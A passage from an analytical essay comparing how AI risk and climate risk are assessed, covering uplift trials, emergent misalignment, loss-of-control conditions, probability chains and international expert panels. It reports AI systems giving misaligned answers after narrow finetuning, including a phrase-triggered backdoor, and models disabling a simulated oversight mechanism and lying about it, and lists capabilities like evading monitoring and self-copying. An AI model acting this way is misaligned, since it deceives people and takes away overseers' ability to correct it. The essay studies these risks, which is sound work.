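In a 2024 study, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent deceptive emails to 101 people. Emails written entirely by AI persuaded 54% of recipients to click on a link. Emails written by human experts did equally well, while generic scam emails persuaded 12%. AI may contribute to crime mainly by making expert-quality emails cheap to produce, and a trial that measures only clicks would not detect this.

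Two trials from 2026 tested whether AI helps novices with biology, a concern because of biological weapons. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that people with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based problems as people with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tested 153 novices on harmless practical tasks in a laboratory. About 5% of those with AI and 7% of those without it completed the central sequence of tasks, a difference which chance could easily explain. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a slight hindrance and a large benefit. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about those available now.

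People's own impressions are a poor substitute for such trials. In 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks that 16 experienced programmers had to do anyway. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Later tools are far better, but this error is a reason to be cautious about any claim of harm or benefit that rests on testimony alone.

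A comparison group without AI will also become harder to find as more people use it routinely. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants had AI and were randomly assigned a newer or older model. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Such a comparison can show how much the newer model adds over the older one, but not how much AI adds overall.

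The trials measure how much AI helps with a task, which is only one step towards harm in the world. Evidence of actual harm consists mostly of recorded cases. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by a panel of 40 scientists, states that sexual abuse material made with AI now circulates more often. It also links severe mental health incidents, including deaths, to chatbots that flatter users and reinforce their beliefs. Judging what would have happened without AI is fairly easy for fake intimate images, since few abusers could have made convincing ones by hand, but much harder for a death, because a vulnerable person might have come to harm anyway.

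A claim that AI has increased a specific harm has the same form as the claim that humans have caused global warming. The evidence supports such a claim for fake images and for cheap, personalised fraud, although the size of the increase is unknown. For biological weapons, experts can so far agree only that AI helps novices on paper and that its practical effect is uncertain.

### Behaviour that developers did not intend

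Developers train a model by rewarding it or having it imitate examples, and the model may learn something other than what they intended. Bengio and colleagues describe a game-playing agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct but did not make the answers correct more often.

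Betley and colleagues found a stranger example in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They took GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, and trained it further on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for the flaws, and the answers did not mention them. When the researchers then asked the model eight selected questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, for example recommending that AI enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions that the team had fixed in advance, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

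The team used control conditions to find the cause. A model trained for the same amount of time on secure code did not change in this way, so the extra training alone was not responsible. Another model learned from the same flawed code, but the users in its examples had asked for it, say for a computer security class, and this model also gave almost no misaligned answers. The flawed code therefore had its effect only when the answers seemed to deceive the user. A model trained to comply with harmful requests agreed to many more of them than the insecure-code model did, but was much less likely to volunteer harmful views. The team also trained a model to write flawed code only when a certain phrase appeared, and its misaligned answers were then largely confined to prompts with that phrase. A developer who did not know the phrase could easily have missed the problem.

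Summerfield and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, think researchers often read too much into results about AI behaviour. In *Lessons from a Chimp* they compare studies of AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. The ape researchers were fond of their animals, relied on striking anecdotes and took signs for sentences when the apes were often copying their trainers. Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in the AI work: single transcripts that readers take as typical, missing control conditions, unclear hypotheses, and words such as "pretends" or "wants" that imply a mind behind the output. They do not dismiss the risk, but they ask for better experiments.

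Their criticism is strong against some well-known demonstrations. Bengio and colleagues describe models that disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it, but the researchers had told those models to achieve a goal "at all costs", so the models may simply have been obeying. The same objection is harder to make against the insecure-code experiment, in which the researchers used several controls and did not ask for the behaviour they found. Still, the word "misaligned" encourages readers to imagine a hostile character, and the difference between 20% and 6% shows how much the result depends on the choice of questions. A second AI model graded the answers, and its judgement may not match a person's.

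Experts who disagree about whether AI can have goals should be able to agree that training a model on a narrow task can cause harmful behaviour in unrelated situations, provided the claim is only about the model's outputs. Developers did not intend this behaviour and might not notice it. The evidence resembles that used to attribute global warming to its cause, and is better in one respect, because researchers can change the suspected cause and train the model again. It rules out the comfortable assumption that a model will do only what its training examples show.

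The claim is only about what training can do. The IPCC's 1990 sentence that humankind is "capable of raising" the average temperature was also a claim about what could happen. Betley and colleagues produced the effect deliberately in a laboratory. Their experiment was not designed to measure how often ordinary training causes anything similar in the models people use, or how much harm results.

### The lack of a guarantee

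In July 2026, the UN panel said that nobody has a dependable way to keep very autonomous AI under control. It also said that nobody can guarantee on scientific grounds that agents, meaning AI systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, will obey their instructions, and that evidence is growing that some already disobey them. The third statement is an observation, and a single well-documented case is enough to make it true. The first two are claims that nobody has found such a method or guarantee.

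It is easier to agree that proof is lacking than to agree on a cause, but the agreement commits people to less. Someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain and someone who thinks it is almost impossible can both accept that there is no guarantee. The IPCC's phrase "cannot be ruled out" has the same weakness. A new method could also make the "no guarantee" claim false next year, whereas no later discovery is likely to change the fact that warming has already happened.

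The claim still has some use because it rules out any company's assurance that its most autonomous systems are certain to stay under control, and it supports keeping other safeguards in place. In Field's survey, about a third of respondents thought people could always turn off an AI that behaves badly, so even this modest claim contradicts what some researchers believe. Bengio and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and call alignment, or making AI systems behave as people intend, an open scientific problem. Their agreement with the UN panel is weaker evidence than it might be, because Bengio chaired their report and co-chairs the panel.

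"Guarantee" is also a demanding standard. Engineers can't guarantee that an airliner will never crash, but they can state how often its parts fail and show that the rate is low. A more informative claim would be that nobody can yet give a well-founded failure rate for the control of highly autonomous AI. This is a stronger criticism of current methods, because other dangerous industries routinely provide such rates.

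### Three conditions for loss of control

According to Bengio and colleagues, AI systems could escape human control only if they had sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gave them the opportunity.

The capabilities an AI might need include making and carrying out long plans, producing false beliefs in people, recognising a test, evading monitoring, and copying itself to other computers. Experts do not agree on which combination would be enough. A harmful propensity could arise because someone deliberately built or instructed a system to undermine control, or because training went wrong, as in the coin experiment. The relevant features of the environment are how critical the systems connected to the AI are, what resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent that can rent computing power and run its own code has many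 more opportunities to cause a catastrophe than a customer service chatbot does.

As a probability, the structure is

P(loss of control) ≤ P(C) × P(H | C) × P(E | C, H)

where C stands for sufficient capabilities, H for a harmful propensity and E for an enabling environment. The vertical bar means "given", so the second factor is the chance of a harmful propensity if the capabilities exist. The product is an upper limit because the three conditions together might still not lead to loss of control.

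Suppose one expert puts the three factors at 90%, 50% and 80%, and another puts them at 30%, 5% and 20%. Their upper limits are 36% and 0.3%, which differ by a factor of 120 although both experts accept the same three conditions. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement over loss of control to different expectations about capabilities, behaviour and deployment. Some experts think AI will never gain the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, while others consider human extinction plausible.

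This claim is conditional, and much of it follows from the meaning of the words. A system that can't escape control, doesn't tend to, or never gets the chance will not escape. The formula for climate sensitivity doesn't specify the values of its inputs either, but it comes from the conservation of energy, and scientists have measured or calculated ranges for F and λ. Researchers have no comparable ranges for a harmful propensity in systems that do not exist yet.

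Researchers can still use the conditions to decide what to look for, and the evidence on capabilities is already changing. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that long-term autonomous operation was not yet feasible and that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. They noted that agents could reliably complete some half-hour programming tasks. By November the best models were completing about half of METR's week-long tasks. The two results are not directly comparable, because reliable completion is a stricter standard than success half the time, but the February judgement needs checking again.

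Unlike the first two, the third condition depends largely on what companies and governments decide, so it is closer to the scenario uncertainty in climate projections. People who expect strict limits on what AI may do can fully agree with a pessimist about the technology and still expect no disaster.

The three conditions apply only to active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. Bengio and colleagues treat passive loss of control separately. In the passive kind, people gradually rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer control the outcome, which could happen even if the AI had no harmful propensity.

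### What two opposed teams accept

People who disagree about nearly everything else should accept any claim in an agreed core. Two groups offered such a test in 2025. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses humans. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. Both sides then wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk, with the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini as organiser. They listed eleven points of agreement after participants in a two-day workshop failed to find strong disagreements about the next few years.

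| Candidate claim | What both teams accept | Where they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities are rising fast | AI will probably match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years | How much a benchmark score reveals about real work |
| AI adds to specific harms | No estimate of harm so far | Not discussed |
| Training has unintended results | AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests miss | How dangerous this becomes as AI improves |
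| No method guarantees control | Alignment is unsolved, and people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | Whether other safeguards can contain very advanced AI |
| Loss of control has conditions | People should not give AI enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned | Whether very advanced AI will arrive soon |

The two teams accept more than the cautious version of the third claim, since they expect misalignment to persist in real systems. They also agree that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. This second point is a recommendation, so it depends on values as well as evidence, and the IPCC would leave it out of its reports.

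Their agreement stops at strong AGI, which the *Common Ground* essay describes as AI that can do virtually everything people can at least as well, only faster and more cheaply. Both sides accept that the world would not be normal if strong AGI arrived within ten years, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect that to happen. In AI Futures' *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side rejects six of the other side's theses, including the view that control without alignment is enough and that people can set "speculative" risks aside. The teams can therefore describe today's systems in the same words and draw opposite conclusions about what to prepare for.

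Six people are also a small sample, and none of them regards the whole subject of AI catastrophe as a distraction. Opponents can also agree on a claim that is false. All six expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. That forecast has already failed in mathematics, where AI systems proved long-standing conjectures in 2026, some with little human guidance. The points about the present, such as the one on alignment, deserve more trust than the forecasts because people can examine the evidence for them now.

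### No settled theory and no measured catastrophe

The Charney group could estimate climate sensitivity in 1979, long before anyone had detected human influence in the temperature record, because scientists already understood the physics of radiation and energy balance. Later measurements confirmed the expected pattern. Experts on loss of control over AI have no comparable theory and no outcome to test one against.

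AI researchers have found regularities, such as the steady growth of time horizons, but without a theory to explain them, nobody can say in advance whether or when they will stop. Researchers also can't derive what a model will do from how they trained it. Betley and colleagues had no full explanation for their own result. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI later found patterns of internal activity, resembling a "toxic persona", that helped to produce the behaviour, and they restored the model with a few hundred harmless training examples. This is progress towards a mechanism, but it doesn't yet allow anyone to predict which behaviours will appear in a much more capable system.

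The lack of theory matters less where researchers can run controlled comparisons. Epidemiologists showed that smoking causes lung cancer before biologists understood how, because they could compare smokers with non-smokers. Trials of people with and without AI, and of models with and without a particular kind of training, can also establish causes. Researchers can therefore test the claims about added harm and unintended behaviour without a theory of AI.

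For loss of control, there is no outcome to compare. Laboratory tests can measure some of the conditions for it, and near misses would provide more evidence, but we lack the theory needed to extend either to a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the evidence is still insufficient to determine whether and how today's capabilities and propensities would scale to loss of control. An optimist may think this uncertainty makes the danger speculative, while a pessimist may think it makes building more powerful systems reckless, and there is no record that either could use to refute the other.

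AI experts also lack firm limits on the disputed range. Climate scientists can rule out a sensitivity close to zero, so anyone who accepts their finding on the cause of warming must also accept that further emissions will bring substantial warming. But someone can accept all five claims about AI and still put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, or at 90%. The UN panel calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma", since the evidence that would narrow the range may come too late to act on.

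## How the remaining uncertainty about AI risk could be quantified

Scientists can estimate climate sensitivity without predicting emissions, but a forecast of catastrophe from AI depends partly on predicting what governments and companies will do. Is there any quantity in AI risk that can be estimated without such predictions?

### Two kinds of uncertainty in one number

Climate projections are uncertain about both what people will do (scenario uncertainty) and how the climate will react (response uncertainty). The IPCC separates the two by estimating the warming for each of a set of assumed emissions paths. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes the five core scenarios of the 2021 IPCC report. That report's very likely range for warming by the end of the century was 1.0 to 1.8°C under the lowest emissions and 3.3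 to 5.7°C under the highest. Human choices account for the gap between these ranges, each of which has a spread because the climate's response is uncertain.

When the IPCC published a new set of scenarios in 2000, some researchers wanted a "most likely" one. The team that developed the scenarios refused to assign probabilities. They thought probabilities would mislead people, because societies and technologies are hard to predict and people change their behaviour in response to what they expect.

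A "probability of doom" merges the two kinds of uncertainty:

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(s) × P(catastrophe | s)

Suppose there are only two possible courses of human action, strict limits on AI and an unrestrained race, and two experts agree that the risk is 1% under limits and 20% in a race. One thinks limits are 90% likely and reports a total of 2.9%. The other thinks a race is 90% likely and reports 18.1%. The sixfold difference comes entirely from their disagreement about politics, though it looks like a disagreement about AI. The totals also hide what a government most needs to know, that limits would cut the risk from 20% to 1%.

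Even with the scenarios separated, a "sensitivity" for AI would be less stable than the climate's. Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation in the same way whoever emits it, but engineers decide how to build an AI system, and a better training method could change its behaviour next year. Any estimate would therefore apply only to particular systems under particular safeguards, and researchers would have to measure it again whenever either changed.

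### Multiplying the steps to a catastrophe

The best-known attempt to estimate the total risk, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), divides the argument into six premises and assigns each a probability, given that the earlier ones are true. It considers systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy, and that make plans and understand how power would help them.

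| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
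| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised the estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith assigns 40% to the third premise because ordinary testing may reveal most problems before anyone uses a system, and because a system may deceive its testers only if it has particular incentives. He also assigns 40% to the fifth premise, because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would still be far from the end of human control.

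Progress in AI is evidence mainly about the first two premises, and even if both were certain, the product would rise only to 9.9%. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether people can build safe systems and stop dangerous ones. Several premises also depend on what companies and governments decide, so the chain of premises still mixes scenario uncertainty with response uncertainty.

Carlsmith warns that multiplying the premises' probabilities can bias the result. People find it hard to imagine properly that all the earlier premises have come true, and they may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the product. The product is also a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. A version with three premises also gives about 5%, but this is weak confirmation because Carlsmith chose the numbers to be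 consistent.

The result also varies widely with the inputs. Carlsmith got about 1% with low estimates for the premises and about 40% with high ones. He also reports that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations came to mind. A shorter chain with invented numbers shows why.

| Step, given the ones above | Low | Middle | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
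| People build sufficiently capable AI | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| It seeks power in unintended ways | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 35 |
| People fail to stop it | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 12 |
| Chance of catastrophe | 0.02% | 3% | 38% | 1,890 |

Experts disagree by at most a factor of 35 on any single step, but their totals differ by a factor of nearly 1,900 because the ratios multiply. If everyone agreed on a probability of 0.3 for power-seeking, the totals would run from 0.3% to 16%, a ratio of 54. Agreement on whether people will build capable AI would narrow the range much less. Evidence about how AI systems behave is therefore more useful here than another forecast of when they will arrive.

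The example assumes that one person gives low numbers at every step and another gives high ones. Errors in the steps are probably correlated, since in Field's survey people who expected AI to have drives of its own also tended to doubt that anyone could switch it off. Correlated errors would cancel out less than independent ones.

Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, argues that averages mislead when the steps are this uncertain. Bates's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6%, and Bates thinks the risk is more likely than not below 3%. If the three totals in the table above are equally plausible, their average is 13.7%, far above the middle value of 3%, because the highest total, 38%, raises it so much. The middle value better describes a typical case, but anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the average, since a one-in-three chance of facing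 a 38% risk is a good reason to act.

### The OECD's four courses to 2030

Another approach is to describe several possible futures without saying how likely each is, as Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) did for the OECD in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*.

| Course | What the best AI can do in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, with unreliable results and substantial human help |
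| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days, with people reviewing important decisions |
| Progress continues | Many professional computer tasks that take people a month, with only high-level direction |
| Progress accelerates | Nearly all mental work at or above human level, though robots mostly lag behind people |

The team interviewed nine specialists, including Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They mostly expected slower or continued progress, but all considered a wide range of outcomes plausible and had little confidence in their predictions. Hobbs and colleagues concluded that the evidence could not rule out any of the four courses, and did not assign them probabilities. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* likewise presents the British government's scenarios as tools for testing policy, "not predictions".

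The IPCC's reason for not assigning probabilities to emissions scenarios applies only partly to the OECD's AI scenarios. An emissions scenario describes what people do, and scientists then calculate how the climate responds. The OECD's scenarios describe how capable AI becomes. That depends partly on choices, such as how much companies invest, and partly on technical facts nobody controls, such as whether current methods will keep working. Experts could reasonably put probabilities on the technical part.

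A closer match to an emissions scenario would specify the inputs to AI development. Hobbs and colleagues report that the computing power used to train the leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010, and that performance has risen predictably with model size, data and computing power. Researchers could therefore ask how much a tenfold increase in computing power improves a model, much as climate scientists ask how much a doubling of carbon dioxide warms the planet. However, these relationships, known as scaling laws, are past trends that could flatten, and developers also improve models in other ways. The estimate would also measure gains in ability rather than the amount of harm.

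Events can still rule out a scenario that hasn't been assigned a probability. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025. Since then, the best models' time horizon on METR's software tasks has reached about one work week, so progress on software tasks did not stall at the level of late 2025. It could still stall at a higher level, as Hobbs and colleagues allowed.

### What economists disagree about

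A conditional forecast asks experts to assume a scenario and then predict the result. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to forecast the United States economy if AI progress by 2030 is slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate scenario 47% and the rapid scenario 14%.

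The researchers could then divide the total variance, a measure of spread, among its sources. A forecast can vary because growth is uncertain within a scenario or because expected growth differs between scenarios. Each part divides again into the uncertainty of individual economists and the disagreement among them. For growth in 2030, the shares were:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Individual uncertainty within scenarios | 78.7% |
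| Disagreement within scenarios | 16.1% |
| Individual uncertainty between scenarios | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between scenarios | 0.3% |

The United Nations panel cites this result as showing that nearly all the disagreement lies within scenarios, and concludes that the debate is about how labour markets absorb AI, not whether AI advances. The panel is right about where the disagreement lies, since 16.1 of the 16.4 points of disagreement are within scenarios. But most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty about what would happen, rather than from disagreement between economists.

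The economists also disagree about AI progress. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of at most 6.7%, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. This disagreement hardly affects their growth forecasts, because they expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth by 2030. Raising the scenario's probability from 6.7% to 20% would add about 0.13 points to expected growth, compared with a standard deviation of 1.5 points for the forecasts.

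The same disagreement would matter far more in forecasts of catastrophe. Suppose two people agree that the risk is 20% after rapid progress and 0.1% otherwise. If one gives rapid progress a 6.7% chance and the other gives it 20%, their overall risk estimates are 1.4% and 4.1%. The economists' result therefore can't show that forecasters of AI catastrophe also disagree mainly about what would happen within each scenario.

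One weakness, which Karger and colleagues point out, is that each scenario combines progress in research, coding, robotics and other areas, so two economists who both imagined rapid progress may have pictured AI with different abilities. Some apparent disagreement about economics could therefore be disagreement about AI, which Cunningham had argued in 2025 was the main reason economists disagree. The researchers also had to exclude 11 to 21% of the economists' forecasts, depending on the question, because the answers were mathematically inconsistent.

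Even so, the survey produced something close to a range for response uncertainty. In a summary with the same title, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that economists gave an 80% interval of 1.0% to 7.0% for yearly growth in 2050, assuming rapid progress. The interval is wide, but it doesn't depend on how likely rapid progress is.

### The returns to automated AI research

AI systems can help to build better AI systems, which may then help even more. This feedback is the part of the AI debate that most resembles the physics of climate sensitivity, and economists have a standard equation for it:

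growth rate of A = c × Rᵃ / Aᵇ

A is the quality of AI software, R is the amount of research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent a describes how much extra effort speeds up progress, and b describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, R rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = c × Aᵃ⁻ᵇ

Progress speeds up if a is larger than b and slows down if a is smaller. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, each doubling of A takes 13% less time than the one before. With the values reversed, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before.

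The difference a − b could in principle be measured, and it would apply regardless of what anyone expected companies to do. But a modest error can change its sign. Researchers need chips to run experiments as well as ideas to test, and Hobbs and colleagues list shortages of computing power and energy among the possible bottlenecks. Suppose effort depends equally on labour and chips, so that R is the square root of their product. With the number of chips fixed, the exponent on AI labour falls from 0.8 to 0.4. This is below b, so progress slows down instead of speeding up as it did in the first calculation.

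Published views of how AI would affect economic growth differ widely. Karger and colleagues cite Trammell and Korinek's review of theoretical models in which automating both production and research makes growth accelerate without a fixed limit. They also cite Erdil and Besiroglu, who give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. The economists in the survey gave a median forecast of only 3.5% growth in 2050 after rapid AI progress.

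In their accelerating scenario, Hobbs and colleagues assume that the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling, and that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Taken literally, this would produce infinitely many doublings within about ten times the time the first one took. Growth must eventually reach some limit, but nobody knows where it is.

Recent evidence from the laboratories conflicts. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, while Naam found that gains inside OpenAI were slower than forecast. The two findings concern different quantities, and neither gives an estimate of a − b. After a one-time doubling in speed, progress could accelerate further, or it could slow as ideas become harder to find. Researchers would need several years of data on software quality, staff, AI labour and chips to tell which is happening, and only the companies have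 most of that data.

### Models of particular harms

Researchers have to define an event before they can estimate its probability. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, found that definitions of loss of control differ on how capable the AI must be and whether people could regain control. They rated 12 scenarios from the literature by severity and by how hard the harm is to stop, then drew three categories from the results: "deviation", which is fairly easy to contain; "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage but can be contained; and "strict" loss of control, such as human extinction.

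If a survey question about "loss of control" doesn't specify which category it means, respondents will in effect answer different questions. Stix and colleagues do not estimate the risk of any scenario, but they call it highly unlikely that society would never face a threat of this kind. Readers can't tell whether that puts the probability of facing one at 90% or 99.9%.

A risk model for a well-defined harm can use more data. For fraud, one could write

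yearly loss = criminals × attempts per criminal × chance of success × loss per success

and then estimate how much AI changes each factor. If clicks in the email trial by Heiding and colleagues are a fair guide, AI multiplies the chance of success by 4.5 for criminals who would otherwise have sent generic scam emails, and by 1 for those who would have sent expert ones. Suppose it also lets them make between one and three times as many attempts. An initial loss of $1 million would then become anything from $1 million to $13.5 million.

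This range is wide and, like Carlsmith's, it comes from multiplying factors together, but researchers can narrow this one with better trials, crime records and interviews with victims. The same model works badly for biological weapons, because there have been so few attacks that nobody has a reliable starting figure for AI to multiply.

Past data may even be misleading about the risk of extinction. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that a trend fitted to deaths caused by AI would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but would describe current technology rather than the future systems people worry about.

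### Should governments use the probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on these probabilities. They do not object to such forecasts as research or as an aid to private decision-makers. But they say a government that restricts people's freedom must justify doing so, and a forecast alone is not a justification. For example, restricting the release of open AI models would heavily burden people who could reasonably reject the forecast behind the restriction.

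Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability of extinction by AI. The first is to use past events, as insurers do with accidents, but there is no comparable set of events for extinction by AI. The second is to use a theory. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids should hit from physics and thousands of small impacts, but there is no such theory for AI. The third is personal judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' explanations and found speculation and no quantitative models.

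They think a good record on other questions would not help much, because skill at predicting elections is weak evidence of skill at predicting extinction. They also argue that scoring can't expose forecasters who exaggerate rare risks. In their example, one forecaster always knows the true probability and reports it, while the other also knows it but never reports a number below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably which forecaster is better.

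That figure depends on the set-up, in which the forecasters answer different questions and few of the questions are about rare events. A direct test is much easier. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events would expect about three to happen. If the true chance of each is one in a million, almost certainly none will, whereas if the 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. Researchers could therefore detect gross exaggeration of rare risks in general. They still couldn't show that skill at judging other rare events carries over to AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection holds on that point.

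Skeptics suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Carlsmith concedes a version of this, writing that the people consulted most about the argument were friends and colleagues who already shared the concern. The bias is plausible, but it does not show how inflated the estimates are, or that the real risk is small.

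The main argument for quantifying AI risk is that governments have to judge how large the risk is even if they refuse to use numbers. Doing nothing makes sense only if the risk is low enough, and nobody can be confident of that without estimating it. Carlsmith argues that actions often amount to bets about the future even when no one states the odds, and that explicit numbers make disagreement more productive than phrases such as "significant risk" do. Forecasters who publish probabilities about AI's progress over the next few years can also be judged on their accuracy.

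Both sides have a point, and how much the numbers matter depends on the cost of the policy. Suppose a measure would cut the risk of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth. If it costs $10 billion, it is worth adopting when the risk is above 1%. Experts' estimates lie on both sides of that line, so the numbers can't settle the matter. If it costs $500 million, the line is at 0.05%, and even a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% should accept it. (For extinction, people would also have to agree on a value for the loss, which is an ethical question.)

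Lempert and colleagues describe a similar approach to climate policy under what the IPCC calls deep uncertainty, where experts don't know or can't agree on the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Planners look for measures that work tolerably well across many futures, and revise them as they learn more. They use probabilities, if at all, when making the final choice. This approach suits cheap or reversible AI policies, such as reporting requirements, better than a permanent ban, which would be costly if the danger turned out to be small.

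### Quantities that could bear a range now

Defending a range requires a defined quantity and evidence that others can examine. A few quantities related to AI risk meet these requirements at least in part, and the table lists them roughly from best to worst supported.

| Quantity | Current range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of AI's horizon on well-specified software tasks | 3.6 to 6.5 months, depending on the period | METR's tests of many models |
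| Effect of mid-2025 AI on novices' success at laboratory biology tasks | 0.74 to 2.62 times | A randomised trial |
| Yearly US growth in 2050 after rapid AI progress | 1.0 to 7.0% | Economists' judgement |
| Speed of Anthropic's AI progress compared with 2024–2025 | 1.3 to 3 times | One outside assessment, with key evidence redacted |

None of these is a probability of catastrophe, and only the laboratory trial bears directly on a way people could be harmed. Researchers could soon estimate how much AI adds to fraud, because the data exist or they could collect them. They could later estimate the returns to automated research if companies released enough data.

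It is too early to give a range for the chance that much more capable AI systems would seek power, or for the chance that people would fail to stop them. Experts can't yet rule out values near zero or near one for either, so neither estimate would meet the IPCC's standard for stating a probability.

Assessors could ask each expert to estimate the chance that AI systems will cause $1 trillion of damage against their operators' wishes within ten years, first assuming strict oversight and then assuming very little. They could publish every answer with its reasons, so that readers would see whether the experts disagree about the technology or about what people will do with it.

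## How international AI assessments reach and report agreement

Two groups of experts assess AI for governments. One writes the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations General Assembly created in August 2025 and which Bengio chairs jointly with the journalist Maria Ressa. Bengio has described the report as inspired by the IPCC, and both groups, like the IPCC, inform policy without recommending specific policies. Neither has adopted the IPCC's calibrated language or its practice of having governments approve text line by line.

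### Who writes the reports and who has the final say

More than 30 people write the *International AI Safety Report*. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and a fuller draft then goes to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 governments and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues say the writers consider the comments and adopt them where appropriate. Under rules the UK government published for the first report, the chair decides who writes it, what it covers and how the final version is worded, so a government's nominee can object to a sentence but can't block it.

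The General Assembly appointed the UN panel's 40 members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. They serve for three years in a personal capacity, and each has promised not to take instructions from any government. They first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Ressa told reporters at a United Nations briefing that the panel wrote the report in about a month and a half. The panel described it as a basis for wider consultation with outside experts. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations (2026) press release.

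| | IPCC | *International AI Safety Report* | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Hundreds of volunteers, many nominated by governments | More than 30 writers, chosen by the chair | 40 members, appointed by the General Assembly |
| Outside review | Experts, then experts and governments | Specialists, government nominees, companies, civil society | Wider consultation planned after the preliminary report |
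| Final say on the summary | Authors and governments together | The chair | The members |
| Treatment of disagreement | Graded confidence, with footnotes for governments' views | Opposing views described, dissent allowed | "Broad consensus", with no duty to endorse every point |
| Defined scale for uncertainty | Confidence and likelihood | None | None |
| Time between main reports | Five to eight years | About a year | A year |

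Governments that have approved an IPCC summary find it awkward to dispute its conclusions later. They can dismiss the AI reports more easily because they never accepted the wording. However, this gives the scientists writing the AI reports more freedom, since no government delegation can fight them over a word, as Saudi Arabia fought IPCC scientists over "unequivocally".

That freedom also gives a few people a lot of influence. The chair of the *International AI Safety Report* has personally put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, far above the sceptics' estimates, and a sceptical reader may suspect that this view affected the wording. Having opponents such as Arvind Narayanan among the advisers provides some protection, but advisers have no veto.

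### How the two groups word agreement

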